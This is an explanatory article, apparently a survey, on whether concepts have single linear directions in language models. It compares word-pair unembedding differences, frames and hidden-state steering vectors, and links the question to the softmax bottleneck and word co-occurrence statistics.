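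The difference between two words' unembedding vectors can be used as a probe for context vectors. This requires no extra assumption about geometry, because the model already takes dot products of unembedding vectors with context vectors. Using the difference to change the output, however, means adding it to a context vector as if it were a difference between two context vectors. Park and colleagues introduce a "causal inner product" to convert differences between unembedding vectors into differences between context vectors.

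### Why it might be an ideal probe

A trained probe learns whatever helps it tell the examples apart, including concepts that are merely correlated with the intended one. Park and colleagues give the example of French texts that are disproportionately about men. A probe trained on these texts to distinguish French from English could treat male characters as evidence of French.

Suppose the first coordinate of a context vector is positive for French and negative for English, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. If all the French training texts are about men and all the English ones are about women, their context vectors might be (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both coordinates predict the language equally well, so a standard probe would give them equal weight and learn the direction (1, −1). For a French text about a woman, with the context vector (1, 1), the probe would return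 0, which doesn't identify the language.

The difference between "roi" and "king" avoids this problem because both words refer to a man. If the difference is (2, 0), its dot product with (1, 1) is 2, and the probe correctly classifies the text as French. This is why Park and colleagues suggest that an unembedding representation might be viewed as an ideal probe, one that contains no information about correlated concepts.

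The advantage depends on the pairs differing in only one respect. For French⇒German, Park and colleagues use pairs such as "ami" and "Freund", the words for "friend". German capitalizes all nouns and French doesn't, so the average difference between French and German nouns also includes capitalization. Choosing word pairs avoids the correlations a probe could pick up from a collection of texts, but the word list can introduce others.

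### The alignment test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested whether such directions exist in the smallest LLaMA-2 model, which has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. They chose 27 concepts: 22 relations from BATS, four pairs of languages, and word frequency, for which they paired common words with less common synonyms. For three of the BATS relations, including small⇒big, they had ChatGPT-4 generate the word pairs, and for country⇒capital they used a separate list.

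| Concept | Example | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| noun⇒plural | album, albums | 63 |
| verb⇒past form | accept, accepted | 47 |
| English⇒French | April, avril | 46 |
| frequent⇒infrequent | bad, terrible | 32 |
| thing⇒color | ant, black | 21 |
| thing⇒part | bus, seats | 13 |
| male⇒female | actor, actress | 11 |
| pronoun⇒possessive | he, his | 4 |

Because each word had to be a single token, many obvious pairs were unavailable. For example, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so there is no unembedding vector for the whole word. Other tokens are whole words but also parts of unrelated words. The token "est" is the French word for east and also the first piece of English words such as "estuary" and "estrogen", and it has the same vector in every case. Park and colleagues could leave out words that were split into several tokens, but not words whose tokens had other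 uses, which they say added a lot of noise.

Park and colleagues estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences of its pairs. To test a pair, they averaged only the concept's other pairs and measured how far the tested pair's difference extends in that direction, known as its projection. Including the tested pair in the average would have biased the result. Suppose a concept has four pairs whose differences are equally long and all at right angles to each other, so that they have no direction in common. Each difference would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the average of all four, because it makes up a quarter of that average. Its similarity with the average of the other three would be 0.

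As a baseline, they projected the differences between the words in 100,000 random pairs onto the same directions. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs were substantially more aligned with the concept's direction than the random pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, which doesn't seem to have a direction of its own.

This is good evidence that the differences have something in common, but it is much weaker than the definition requires. A projection measures only how far a difference extends in one direction. In the toy model, "queen" minus "man" is (2, 2) and "woman" minus "king" is (−2, 2). These differences are at right angles, yet both have a projection of 2 onto the gender direction (0, 1), as the properly matched pairs do.

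Shuffling the pairs doesn't change the average projection of their differences onto a fixed direction, because that average depends only on the average vector of the first words and the average vector of the second words. A high average shows, for example, that the female words lie further in one direction than the male words on average, but not that "queen" differs from "king" in the same way that "actress" differs from "actor". Comparing the real pairs with shuffled pairs, using the whole difference vectors instead of just their projections, would be a stricter test than comparing them with random words.

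This might also explain why thing⇒color passed the test and thing⇒part failed. Neither relation fits the definition of a concept well, since you can't change an ant into "black" and leave everything else the same. But colour words form a close group, so subtracting thing vectors from colour vectors should leave a common component, however the words are paired. Parts such as "seats" and "engine" have less in common. Drozd and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their method, which looks for words of the right type, improved results for suffixes such as "-ness" but not for synonyms, which belong to no single type.

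### Detecting French and Spanish

Park and colleagues also tested whether a direction derived from word pairs can classify ordinary text. They took 218 passages from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia, each cut off at various lengths just before a word such as "musique" or "música". The passages were not translations of each other. For each passage, they computed the dot product of LLaMA-2's context vector with the French⇒Spanish direction, which they had estimated from 35 word pairs. According to the theorem, the dot product should be negative for French and positive for Spanish.

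As expected, the histograms showed the two languages clearly separated. As a control, Park and colleagues repeated the test with the male⇒female direction. The results for French and Spanish then overlapped, so the separation depended on which concept direction was used.

The result means that a short list of translated words is enough to build a language detector, without any training on text. But the detector could work even if the 35 differences pointed in very different directions. In a Spanish passage, the model presumably gives most Spanish words a higher logit than their French translations. When it does so for all 35 pairs, each difference has a positive dot product with the context vector, and so does their average, whatever the angles between them. The Wikipedia test therefore shows that the average works as a probe, but it adds little evidence that the individual differences are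 parallel.

### Newer models

Lee and colleagues warn that evidence of a linear representation in one model doesn't guarantee the same result in another with different training data or a different architecture, so it's important to repeat the tests on models newer than LLaMA-2.

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did so for Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, and the older Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. They tested all 28 pairs of eight European languages, plus three concepts unrelated to language, including male⇒female. As in the original test, they compared each word pair with the average of the others and used random word pairs as a baseline.

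In Qwen3-4B, the random differences had an average projection close to zero, while the counterfactual pairs clearly aligned with their concept's direction. The two groups separated fully for male⇒female and partially for most pairs of languages. The separation was weakest for languages that are closely related or, according to Marinov and colleagues, poorly represented in the model. Dutch and Swedish, for instance, were only weakly aligned, though more so than random words. These results support the original finding in a newer model, but for a narrower range of concepts. This test also relied on projections, so it leaves the same doubt about how parallel the pairs are.

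Marinov and colleagues also repeated the Wikipedia test. Directions that involved French or Spanish clearly separated French from Spanish passages, while male⇒female and German⇒English did not. However, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated them too, although the passages were in neither language. This makes it a less specific probe than the theory might suggest. Marinov and colleagues attribute the partial separation to similarities between related languages.

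*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) checks the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues in a different way, using four small models from 2024, including Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2b. Unembedding vectors vary much more along some directions than along others. The paper measures how much of each concept's average difference lies along the high-variance directions. Its score is positive if the difference is concentrated in those directions and negative if it is concentrated in the low-variance ones.

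The concepts had an average score of about 0.07, compared with about −0.10 for 1,000 random token pairs. This gap was statistically significant in all four models, which shows that differences between counterfactual pairs are not typical of differences between tokens. But two vectors can both lie in high-variance directions and still be at right angles, so this result doesn't show that the differences for any one concept are parallel.

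All of these tests only work for concepts that have a list of suitable word pairs. Lee and colleagues point out that many features that researchers study have no such list. For example, the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet has no natural counterfactual pair, because no other word differs from the bridge's name in just one respect.

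## The case for directions that do not depend on word pairs

Many concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, have no suitable word pairs, so some researchers compute concept directions from hidden states instead. They run the model on two sets of texts that differ in the concept, such as true and false statements, and subtract the hidden states for one set from those for the other. They can do this at any layer and for any concept they can illustrate with texts. Word-pair differences can only be computed for words that have their own unembedding vectors, and even those vectors can be misleading.

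### Words that span several tokens

In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens in the entries of the Open Multilingual WordNet, a database that groups words from many languages by meaning. For most of the models they examined, fewer than 1 per cent of the entries were single tokens. This figure exaggerates the problem for everyday text, because the database contains many rare words and multi-word expressions, while common words are often single tokens. But some concepts have hardly any single-token words. For "vegetarian", Valois and colleagues mention "meatless" and "herbivore", which are each several tokens long.

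Using only part of a word doesn't solve the problem, because unrelated words can share a token, as with "est" in LLaMA-2. They can even share all their tokens. Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the same two tokens in reverse order spell "mitad", Spanish for "half".

The log-odds identity also fails when a word is split into several tokens. To write "admit", the model produces "ad" and then, from a new context vector, "mit". The word's log-probability is the sum of two terms that depend on different context vectors, so no single difference vector gives the log-odds of "admit" against another word.

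### One vector for several meanings

A token has the same unembedding vector in all its senses. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. Some tokens belong to two languages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists "bald", "fast", "Rat" and "Gift", which mean "soon", "almost", "advice" and "poison" in German.

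Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem if each ambiguity affects only one pair. "Actor" and "actress" do not name playing cards, so in an average of 11 pairs, the part of "queen" minus "king" that comes from card games shrinks to one eleventh of its size.

Averaging doesn't remove a difference that most pairs share, such as the capital letters of German nouns. Word frequency could cause the same problem without anyone noticing. Park and colleagues found that the differences between common and rare synonyms share a direction in LLaMA-2. Suppose the female word is the rarer one in most pairs, as "actress" probably is compared with "actor". If the first coordinate stands for gender and the second for rarity, the differences might be (2, 1), (2, 1.5) and (2, 0.5). Their average is (2, 1), and adding more pairs of the same kind won't bring the second coordinate to zero. A text with the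 context vector (0, 1), which favours rare words but has nothing to do with women, would then get a positive reading for "female".

Hidden states have an advantage here because they depend on the surrounding text. The hidden state at "queen" in a chess report can differ from the one at "queen" in an article about the monarchy, though both start from the same input embedding.

### Concepts that no pair of words expresses

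Some concepts have no suitable word pair. Nguyen and Leng give the example of truthfulness. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single word makes it false, since "flat" is correct in a sentence about a table.

The unembedding vector for "true" minus the one for "false" only measures whether the model is more likely to write "true" or "false" next. This is informative after "The earth is flat. This statement is", where one of the two words is likely to come next. In the middle of a news article, neither word is likely to come next, and the model's preference between them is a poor guide to whether the article is accurate.

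Some concepts, such as language, have more than two values, but a difference of unembedding vectors compares only two. Three languages give three differences, and any one of them can be computed from the other two, since German − French = (German − English) − (French − English). Eight languages give 28 pairs but at most seven independent directions, and no single one of these represents language as a whole. It seems more natural to give each language its own vector, and Park and colleagues later did something similar for categories such as "animal".

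A more basic difficulty is that the relation "next day" cannot have a concept direction, as Park and colleagues define it, in any model that has different vectors for different days of the week. The seven differences (Tuesday minus Monday, Wednesday minus Tuesday, and so on up to Monday minus Sunday) sum to zero, because each day is added once and subtracted once. If they all pointed in the same direction, as the definition requires, their sum would be a positive multiple of that direction, not zero.

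Language models seem to represent such concepts as circles. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle, the direction of the step from one day to the next turns by about 51 degrees each day. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday are therefore about 154 degrees apart, or nearly opposite. Rotating the circle by about 51 degrees moves every day to the next, but adding the same vector to every day does not.

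Lee and colleagues also list studies that found spirals, such as for the numbers in two-digit addition in Llama-3-8B. These shapes are evidence against the claim that every concept has a single direction, whether researchers derive that direction from unembedding vectors or from hidden states. Using pairs of texts instead of word pairs doesn't help with a circle, because describing one takes two directions and an angle.

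### Words as ordered sets of vectors

Valois and colleagues try to handle multi-token words while still using unembedding vectors. They represent a word as a frame, which is an ordered sequence of linearly independent vectors. The frame for "admit" consists of the unembedding vector for "ad" followed by the one for "mit". Before building frames, they subtract the mean unembedding vector from each token's vector.

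They compare two frames position by position. If all token vectors have length 1, the correlation between word A with m tokens and word B with n tokens is

(a₁ · b₁ + a₂ · b₂ + …) / √(m · n),

where the sum ends with the last token of the shorter word. (The dot products in the paper include the reweighting of the causal inner product, which we leave out here.)

Suppose the token "ad" has the vector (1, 0) and "mit" has the vector (0, 1). "Admit" has a correlation of (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 with itself. Its correlation with "mitad" is 0, because their first tokens are at right angles and so are their second tokens. If we had averaged each word's tokens, both words would have the vector (0.5, 0.5), and we couldn't tell them apart.

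The comparison also has a weakness. "Admit" and "ad" have a correlation of 1 / √2, or 0.71, only because they start with the same token. Two words with related meanings can still have a low correlation if their related tokens are in different positions.

A concept is an average over the frames of all words that share a meaning. WordNet provides these groups of words, one of which contains "car", "automobile" and "auto", and the Spanish words "coche" and "automóvil". Valois and colleagues add up the vectors of all first tokens, then those of all second tokens, and so on, using zeros for words with fewer tokens. The concept is the frame closest to these sums. They built more than 100,000 concepts this way.

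Subtracting the vector for the concept "man" from the one for "woman" gives a direction for male⇒female. This doesn't require matching individual words, because the average difference is the same however the words are paired. But without matched pairs, a researcher can't test whether the individual differences are parallel.

Valois and colleagues tested their approach on three model families from 2024, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3. They first checked whether words are frames, and found that the token vectors of over 99 per cent of words were linearly independent. However, we would expect the same of random vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, three or four vectors are dependent only in special cases, such as when a word contains the same token twice. Valois and colleagues acknowledge that the high dimension makes independence easy to achieve.

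They then projected each word's frame onto the frames of its concepts. The projections were positive, while those of random frames were close to zero. This is better evidence that WordNet's groups correspond to something in the unembedding vectors. But as they describe the test, the average they compare each word with includes that word, which by itself makes the projection positive, especially in small groups. Park and colleagues had left out the tested pair for this reason.

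### Guiding a model with frames

Valois and colleagues also used their concepts to influence the text a model generates. At each step, their method appends each of the k most likely next tokens to the text in turn. It then compares the hidden states at the last few positions with the concept's frame and keeps the token with the highest correlation. For example, if a text begins with "I like" and the candidates are "beef", "football" and "fruits", the method should select "fruits" when the concept is "vegetarian". The method doesn't alter hidden states, so it can only choose among tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability.

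When Valois and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to describe women, it mostly listed family roles. Guiding it towards "woman" and away from "male" made it emphasize biological traits more, and guiding it the other way made it emphasize leadership and social position more. They take this as evidence of stereotypes in the model.

The quantitative test used at least 1,000 sentences in each language that a model supports, but only one concept, "woman" minus "man". Without guidance, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 drifted towards "man" as it wrote. Guidance reduced this drift but didn't remove it completely. The effect was stronger when the method could choose among more candidates (a larger k), but large values of k can also make the text incoherent. Guidance had a much larger effect in Hindi and Thai than in the six other languages tested with this model. Larger Gemma 2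 models responded more than smaller ones, larger Phi 3 models responded less, and size made little difference for Llama 3.1.

The main problem with these results is that the outcome measure is the text's projection onto the concept's frame, which is closely related to the quantity the method maximises when it chooses each token. An increase is therefore almost inevitable and doesn't show that readers would find the text more about women. The examples suggest that they sometimes would, but confirming this would require independent ratings of the texts.

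Frames solve the problem of multi-token words better than the other problems. Averaging over synonyms should weaken unwanted senses, because "monarch" shares the royal sense of "king" but not the chess sense. But an average over words for truth still represents the topic of truth, not whether a statement is true, and a false statement can be about that topic too.

### Estimating a direction from hidden states

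Nguyen and Leng's method, SAND (Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences), can also handle truthfulness because it starts from pairs of prompts. One prompt might contain a question with a correct answer, and the other the same question with an incorrect answer. The activation difference is the first prompt's hidden state minus the second's at the same layer.

Each pair gives a slightly different vector, and the question is how to combine them. Nguyen and Leng treat this as a statistical problem. They divide each difference by its length, so that only its direction remains, and call the results x₁, …, xₙ. They then assume that these are random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions. Its density is

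f(x) = C(κ) · exp(κ μ · x).

Here μ is the true concept direction, with length 1. The number κ determines how closely the draws cluster around μ, and C(κ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If κ is 0, all directions are equally likely.

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the μ under which the observed directions would have been most probable. The logarithm of their joint density is

n · log C(κ) + κ μ · (x₁ + … + xₙ).

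The first term doesn't depend on μ. For any positive κ, the second is largest when μ points in the same direction as the sum in brackets. The estimate is therefore

μ̂ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / ‖x₁ + … + xₙ‖.

The best estimate is the sum of the normalised differences, scaled to length 1. A common older method, the mean difference, does not normalise them. Suppose three prompt pairs give the differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10). Their plain sum is (2, 10), which points mostly along the long vector. SAND shortens that vector to (0, 1) and returns the direction of (2, 1), which is closer to the two differences that agree.

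The derivation assumes that the differences scatter around a single direction. If half of them point one way and half another, the formula still returns a direction between the two, which may describe neither group.

A second version of SAND normalises differently and depends partly on unembedding vectors. It divides each difference δ by the length of Cδ, where C is the unembedding matrix with its average row subtracted from every row. When δ is a difference between context vectors at the last layer, Cδ lists each token's logit change minus the average change. This version therefore gives less weight to differences with a large effect on the output.

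In experiments with LLaMA-2 models, both versions of SAND and the mean difference gave very similar directions. Nguyen and Leng attribute the similarity between the two versions to C stretching vectors by similar amounts in most directions. They suspect that the mean difference is also similar because hidden states cluster in a narrow cone. Another possible explanation is that the activation differences have similar lengths, so normalising them changes little. Braun found that such lengths varied little around their average for 36 other concepts in a LLaMA-2 model. SAND may therefore be more useful as a justification for the mean difference than as a new way to find directions.

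### What SAND achieves

Nguyen and Leng tested SAND by using its directions to answer multiple-choice questions. They compared the results with those of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, except for RACE, where the results are for the 7-billion-parameter model only.

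| Benchmark | Subject | PCA | SAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| OpenBookQA | general knowledge | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday concepts | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| ARC-Easy | science | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | science | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| RACE | reading comprehension | 45.9 | 49.9 |

On TruthfulQA, the models got 32.3 per cent right on average when they answered in the standard way. SAND and PCA both nearly doubled this with just six example questions, which strongly supports deriving directions from hidden states. Their results usually differed only slightly. SAND's directions were so close to the mean difference that the mean difference would probably have done about as well, but Nguyen and Leng didn't include it in their accuracy comparison.

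They also tested whether adding a direction to the last layer changes the output as intended, using 15 texts for which "king" was the most likely next word. The male⇒female direction raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king", and the lowercase⇒uppercase direction raised those of "King" against "king". The French⇒Spanish direction had little effect on either, as intended. PCA's directions for gender and capitalization had the opposite of the intended effect. This might only be because PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive, but a wrong sign wouldn't explain why its French⇒Spanish direction raised "King".

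This experiment shows that activation differences can work for concepts that already have good word pairs. It doesn't show that SAND can do without word pairs, because the prompts were single words from Park and colleagues' lists of pairs and the outcome was the log-odds between two words. For truthfulness, the evidence is accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

### Whatever else separates the texts

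An activation difference reflects every difference the model registers between the two sets of texts, not just the intended concept. In Nguyen and Leng's experiment on TruthfulQA, the six correct answers came from the benchmark's own examples, while a LLaMA-2 model wrote the six incorrect ones. The resulting direction may therefore partly distinguish the benchmark's style from that model's. Its accuracy on new questions shows that it contains information about correctness, but it may contain other information too.

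A researcher can make the two texts in each pair as similar as possible. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" differ in one word, but the difference still includes everything that distinguishes France from Italy. The researcher has to hope that this averages out over many pairs, as with the card ranks of "king" and "queen". It's easy to see what differs in a word pair, but two sets of paragraphs could differ in length, tone or topic, and it's hard to check for all of these.

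Such unintended differences matter in practice. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) studied activation differences as steering vectors, which are added to hidden states to change the output. Depending on the concept, spurious biases substantially affected how well this worked for each input. According to Braun, these biases included the models' preference for certain answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even when the training examples were balanced. For several concepts, the vectors also stopped working well after reasonable changes to the prompt.

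### When steering vectors fail

In a master's thesis, Braun investigates why steering works for some concepts and not others. The experiments use the chat version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. One set tests for short-sightedness, with questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

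For each behaviour, Braun took 250 questions and appended either the answer that matched the behaviour or the one that didn't. He recorded the hidden state at the answer in layer 13 of 32 and averaged the differences to get a steering vector. He then added this vector to the hidden states in the same layer while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how much the difference between the logits of the two answers, such as "A" and "B", changed. Wang and colleagues used the same logit difference to measure the model's preference between names.

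Braun also tried six other ways of writing the training prompts, some with explicit instructions and some with five worked examples. With all seven prompt types, steering moved the answers in the intended direction on average. But between 29 and 43 per cent of individual answers moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, about half of the answers moved the wrong way, and for some prompt types the average effect was negative.

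More training questions wouldn't have helped much, because for most behaviours a vector computed from 150 questions already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. The vectors were well determined, but many of them averaged differences that had little in common.

Braun computed the cosine similarity between each question's activation difference and the steering vector. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with higher similarities and moved fewer of their answers the wrong way. It also worked better when the hidden states for matching and non-matching answers were far apart along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Both relationships were statistically significant across the 36 behaviours. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern and concludes that steering is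 unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

The more the differences vary in direction, the more they cancel out when averaged, and the shorter the steering vector is compared with them. Individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all differences for a behaviour have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest. Both values are well above the 0.04 expected for 500 vectors at right angles to each other. But a cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so even the best steering vectors were only rough summaries of the differences.

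A single vector computed from hidden states works well for all inputs only if the individual differences roughly agree. Park and colleagues require the same of word pairs, which weakens the argument for preferring hidden states. Using texts instead of words lets researchers study more concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that each concept has a direction. A word-pair difference also has an exact meaning at the output even when it isn't parallel to any others, whereas researchers have to test an activation difference to find out what it does.

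In one of Braun's tests, linear classifiers could separate the two kinds of hidden states even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the concept had a direction and averaging failed to find it, because he tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 hidden states he had trained them on. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if the labels are random.

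The study covers only one model, one steering method and multiple-choice questions, and Braun notes that the relationships are correlations. He suspects that both the agreement between differences and the success of steering result from how the model represents a behaviour. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard with the others, which gives this some support. Tan and colleagues also found that steerability depended more on the set of questions than on the model.

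But the steering vectors themselves depended heavily on the prompts. For the same behaviour, vectors from different types of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. At the low end, the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, although they should represent the same concept. Braun's explanation is that some prompts already contained an answer and others didn't, so the model was about to generate different text when he recorded its hidden states. Deriving a direction from hidden states therefore removes the dependence on word pairs, but the result can depend just as much on which prompts are used.

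## Why training might make word-pair differences parallel, and what prevents it

A concept has a single direction only if the differences computed for it are parallel. Word-pair differences are parallel exactly when the model's predictions meet a certain condition, so researchers can work out when training should make them parallel and when it shouldn't. For hidden states, they can only find out by measuring the differences.

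### Parallel differences mean proportional log-odds

Let δ₁ be the unembedding vector of "queen" minus that of "king", and let δ₂ be the unembedding vector of "woman" minus that of "man". If δ₁ and δ₂ are parallel, then δ₁ = α δ₂ for some positive α. By the measurement theorem, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are α times those of "woman" against "man" in every context.

The reverse holds under one condition. Suppose the log-odds are proportional in every context. Then

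c · (δ₁ − α δ₂) = 0 for every context vector c,

so the vector in brackets is at right angles to all context vectors. If the context vectors span the space, which means that every vector in it is a weighted sum of context vectors, only the zero vector has this property. It follows that δ₁ = α δ₂.

In the toy model, the contexts (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5) span the plane. In both, the log-odds are 1 for "queen" against "king" and 0.5 for "actress" against "actor", so the two differences must be parallel. The context (1, 0.5) alone wouldn't be enough to prove this. A difference of (1, 0) between "queen" and "king" would also give log-odds of 1 there, although it is at right angles to the actual difference, (0, 2). Similarly, if a real model's context vectors hardly vary in some direction, two differences can have very different components in that direction with almost no effect on the predictions.

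### Rankings that parallel differences rule out

Since α is positive, no context can favour "king" over "queen" and also "woman" over "man", a constraint already familiar from the chess example.

If the differences are equal as well as parallel, the four vectors form a parallelogram, and u(queen) + u(man) = u(king) + u(woman). The same equation then holds for the logits in every context. In the four-word example, "queen" and "man" had logits of 2.5 and −0.5, and "king" and "woman" had logits of 1.5 and 0.5, so both pairs sum to 2.0.

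In terms of probabilities, P(queen) · P(man) = P(king) · P(woman). Suppose a text makes "king" and "woman" equally likely, with probability p each. Then P(queen) · P(man) = p², so P(queen) + P(man) is at least 2p. The four probabilities add up to at least 4p, and their total can't exceed 1, so p can't exceed 25 per cent, even if "king" and "woman" are the only sensible continuations.

In *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, Chang and McCallum (2022) give the example of a text that stops just before a jester chooses whether to bow first to the woman or the king. A context vector that gives both words high scores must lie near the midpoint between their vectors. If the vectors for "woman", "king", "queen" and "man" form a parallelogram, this is also the midpoint between "queen" and "man", so those two words get high scores as well.

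Their first theorem extends this from parallelograms to any set of words whose unembedding vectors are linearly dependent, meaning that one vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the vectors also lie on one side of a plane through the origin, some subset of the words cannot all have positive logits above those of the remaining words. In the simplest case, u(b) = 2u(a), so b's logit is always twice a's, and a can't have a positive logit higher than b's. The restriction to positive logits is a little awkward, because adding a constant to every logit can change their signs without changing the output. The parallelogram doesn't need this restriction, since the constant is added twice on each side of the equation, so it cancels.

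The term "softmax bottleneck" comes from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), which makes a different argument. It considers a table of the true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per word. If the table's rank (roughly, the number of independent patterns in it) exceeds the dimension of the context vectors by more than 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in some context. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) still gives this as a limit of the output layer. The rank argument suggests that wider vectors would solve the problem. But by Chang and McCallum's argument, if the four words form an exact parallelogram, "king" and "woman" can't be the top two words at any width.

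Parallelograms in real models are only approximate, so Chang and McCallum's second theorem allows for an error. Let ε be u(king) + u(woman) − u(queen) − u(man). If "king" and "woman" both have logits higher than the other two words by a margin of m, then 2m is at most c · ε, which is at most the length of c times the length of ε. In their example, c has a length of at most 20 and ε a length below 0.01. The margin is then less than 0.1, so "king" can be at most about 10 per cent more probable than "queen".

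### How much the constraint matters in GPT-2

Chang and McCallum measured how close the vectors for sets of four analogy words come to linear dependence in GPT-2, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and two sizes of Google's T5. In every model, the analogy words were closer to linear dependence than four random words were. Larger models' vectors weren't reliably further from it. Compared with the smallest GPT-2, GPT-J's vectors were further from dependence for analogies but closer to it for groups of similar words.

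To test whether this affects predictions, they took sets of four words from the Google analogy test and inserted two words from each set into templates. One text mentions visits to Paris and Germany and ends with "I love one of the places more, which is". "Paris" and "Germany" are diagonally opposite corners of a parallelogram whose other corners are "France" and "Berlin". For comparison, other texts used two words on the same edge, such as "king" and "queen", which a single context vector can rank above the rest.

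They trained GPT-2 small on 122,000 such texts and tested it on word pairs it hadn't seen. They kept the unembedding vectors fixed because otherwise the model quickly memorized the training pairs. The table gives perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the right word. The multi-facet version, their remedy, uses several context vectors.

| Relation | Diagonal, standard | Diagonal, multi-facet | Edge, standard | Edge, multi-facet |
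|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 3.30 | 2.15 | 2.42 | 2.28 |
| Capitals of the world | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.91 | 1.78 |
| Cities in US states | 2.25 | 1.82 | 2.26 | 2.00 |
| Family (male and female words) | 2.95 | 2.63 | 2.38 | 2.24 |

The remedy helped more with diagonal words in every row, as the theory predicts. But it helped least with diagonal words in the family group, which includes "king" and "queen", so the constraint probably explains only part of GPT-2's difficulty with them.

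The Paris example also shows how inexact the parallelogram is. Standard GPT-2 gave "Paris" a probability of 0.893, "France" 0.045 and "Germany" 0.033. If the parallelogram were exact, "Berlin" would have a probability of 0.893 × 0.033 / 0.045, or 0.65, but all words other than those three shared only 0.029. The logits of "Paris" and "Germany" therefore summed to at least 3.1 more than those of "France" and "Berlin". GPT-2 still ranked "France" above "Germany" despite this large departure from the constraint.

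*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) attributes the problem to each word having the same output vector in every context. Chang and McCallum built on the mixture of softmaxes, a method from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, instead of changing the output vectors with the context. The mixture computes several context vectors for the same text, turns each into probabilities, and takes a weighted average of the results.

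In the toy model, the context vector (2, −2) gives "king" a probability of 0.964, and (−2, 2) gives "woman" the same probability. Each distribution obeys the product rule, but their average doesn't, because it gives "king" and "woman" 0.482 each and "queen" and "man" only 0.018 each.

Chang and McCallum added two refinements. They computed the context vectors from nine hidden states instead of one, and for one of the three softmaxes they divided the vocabulary into four parts with separate context vectors. On ordinary web text, this lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 small from 18.72 to 18.29, closing about 15 per cent of the gap to the next larger GPT-2. It also raised the time per batch from 84 to 138 milliseconds. The benefit was about three times as large in the tenth of contexts where the new model spread its predictions over words that were far apart. So the constraint makes predictions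 measurably worse, but only modestly on average and mainly for ambiguous texts.

### Explanations from word co-occurrence

If exact parallelism makes some predictions worse, why do the differences come anywhere near it? Most answers were developed for word2vec and GloVe and start from how often words occur near each other. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))],

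where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together. It is zero if they meet as often as chance would predict. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts that Levy and Goldberg linked word2vec to this measure in 2014, by showing that its training amounts to factorizing a table of PMI values. Suppose the factorization is exact, so that the dot product of two words' vectors equals their PMI. Then for any neighbouring word x,

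w(x) · (w(queen) − w(king)) = log [P(x | queen) / P(x | king)].

This has the same form as the log-odds identity, with a neighbouring word in place of the text. By the spanning argument, the two gender differences are equal if every neighbour x has the same ratio for "queen" and "king" as for "woman" and "man". For example, if "she" is five times as common near "queen" as near "king", it must also be five times as common near "woman" as near "man".

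This isn't quite enough for a language model, which must also predict how common words are overall, something PMI leaves out. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" near x are the logarithm above plus their overall log-odds. If "queen" is rarer relative to "king" than "woman" is relative to "man", a model with accurate predictions won't have exactly parallel differences, even if the condition on neighbouring words holds exactly.

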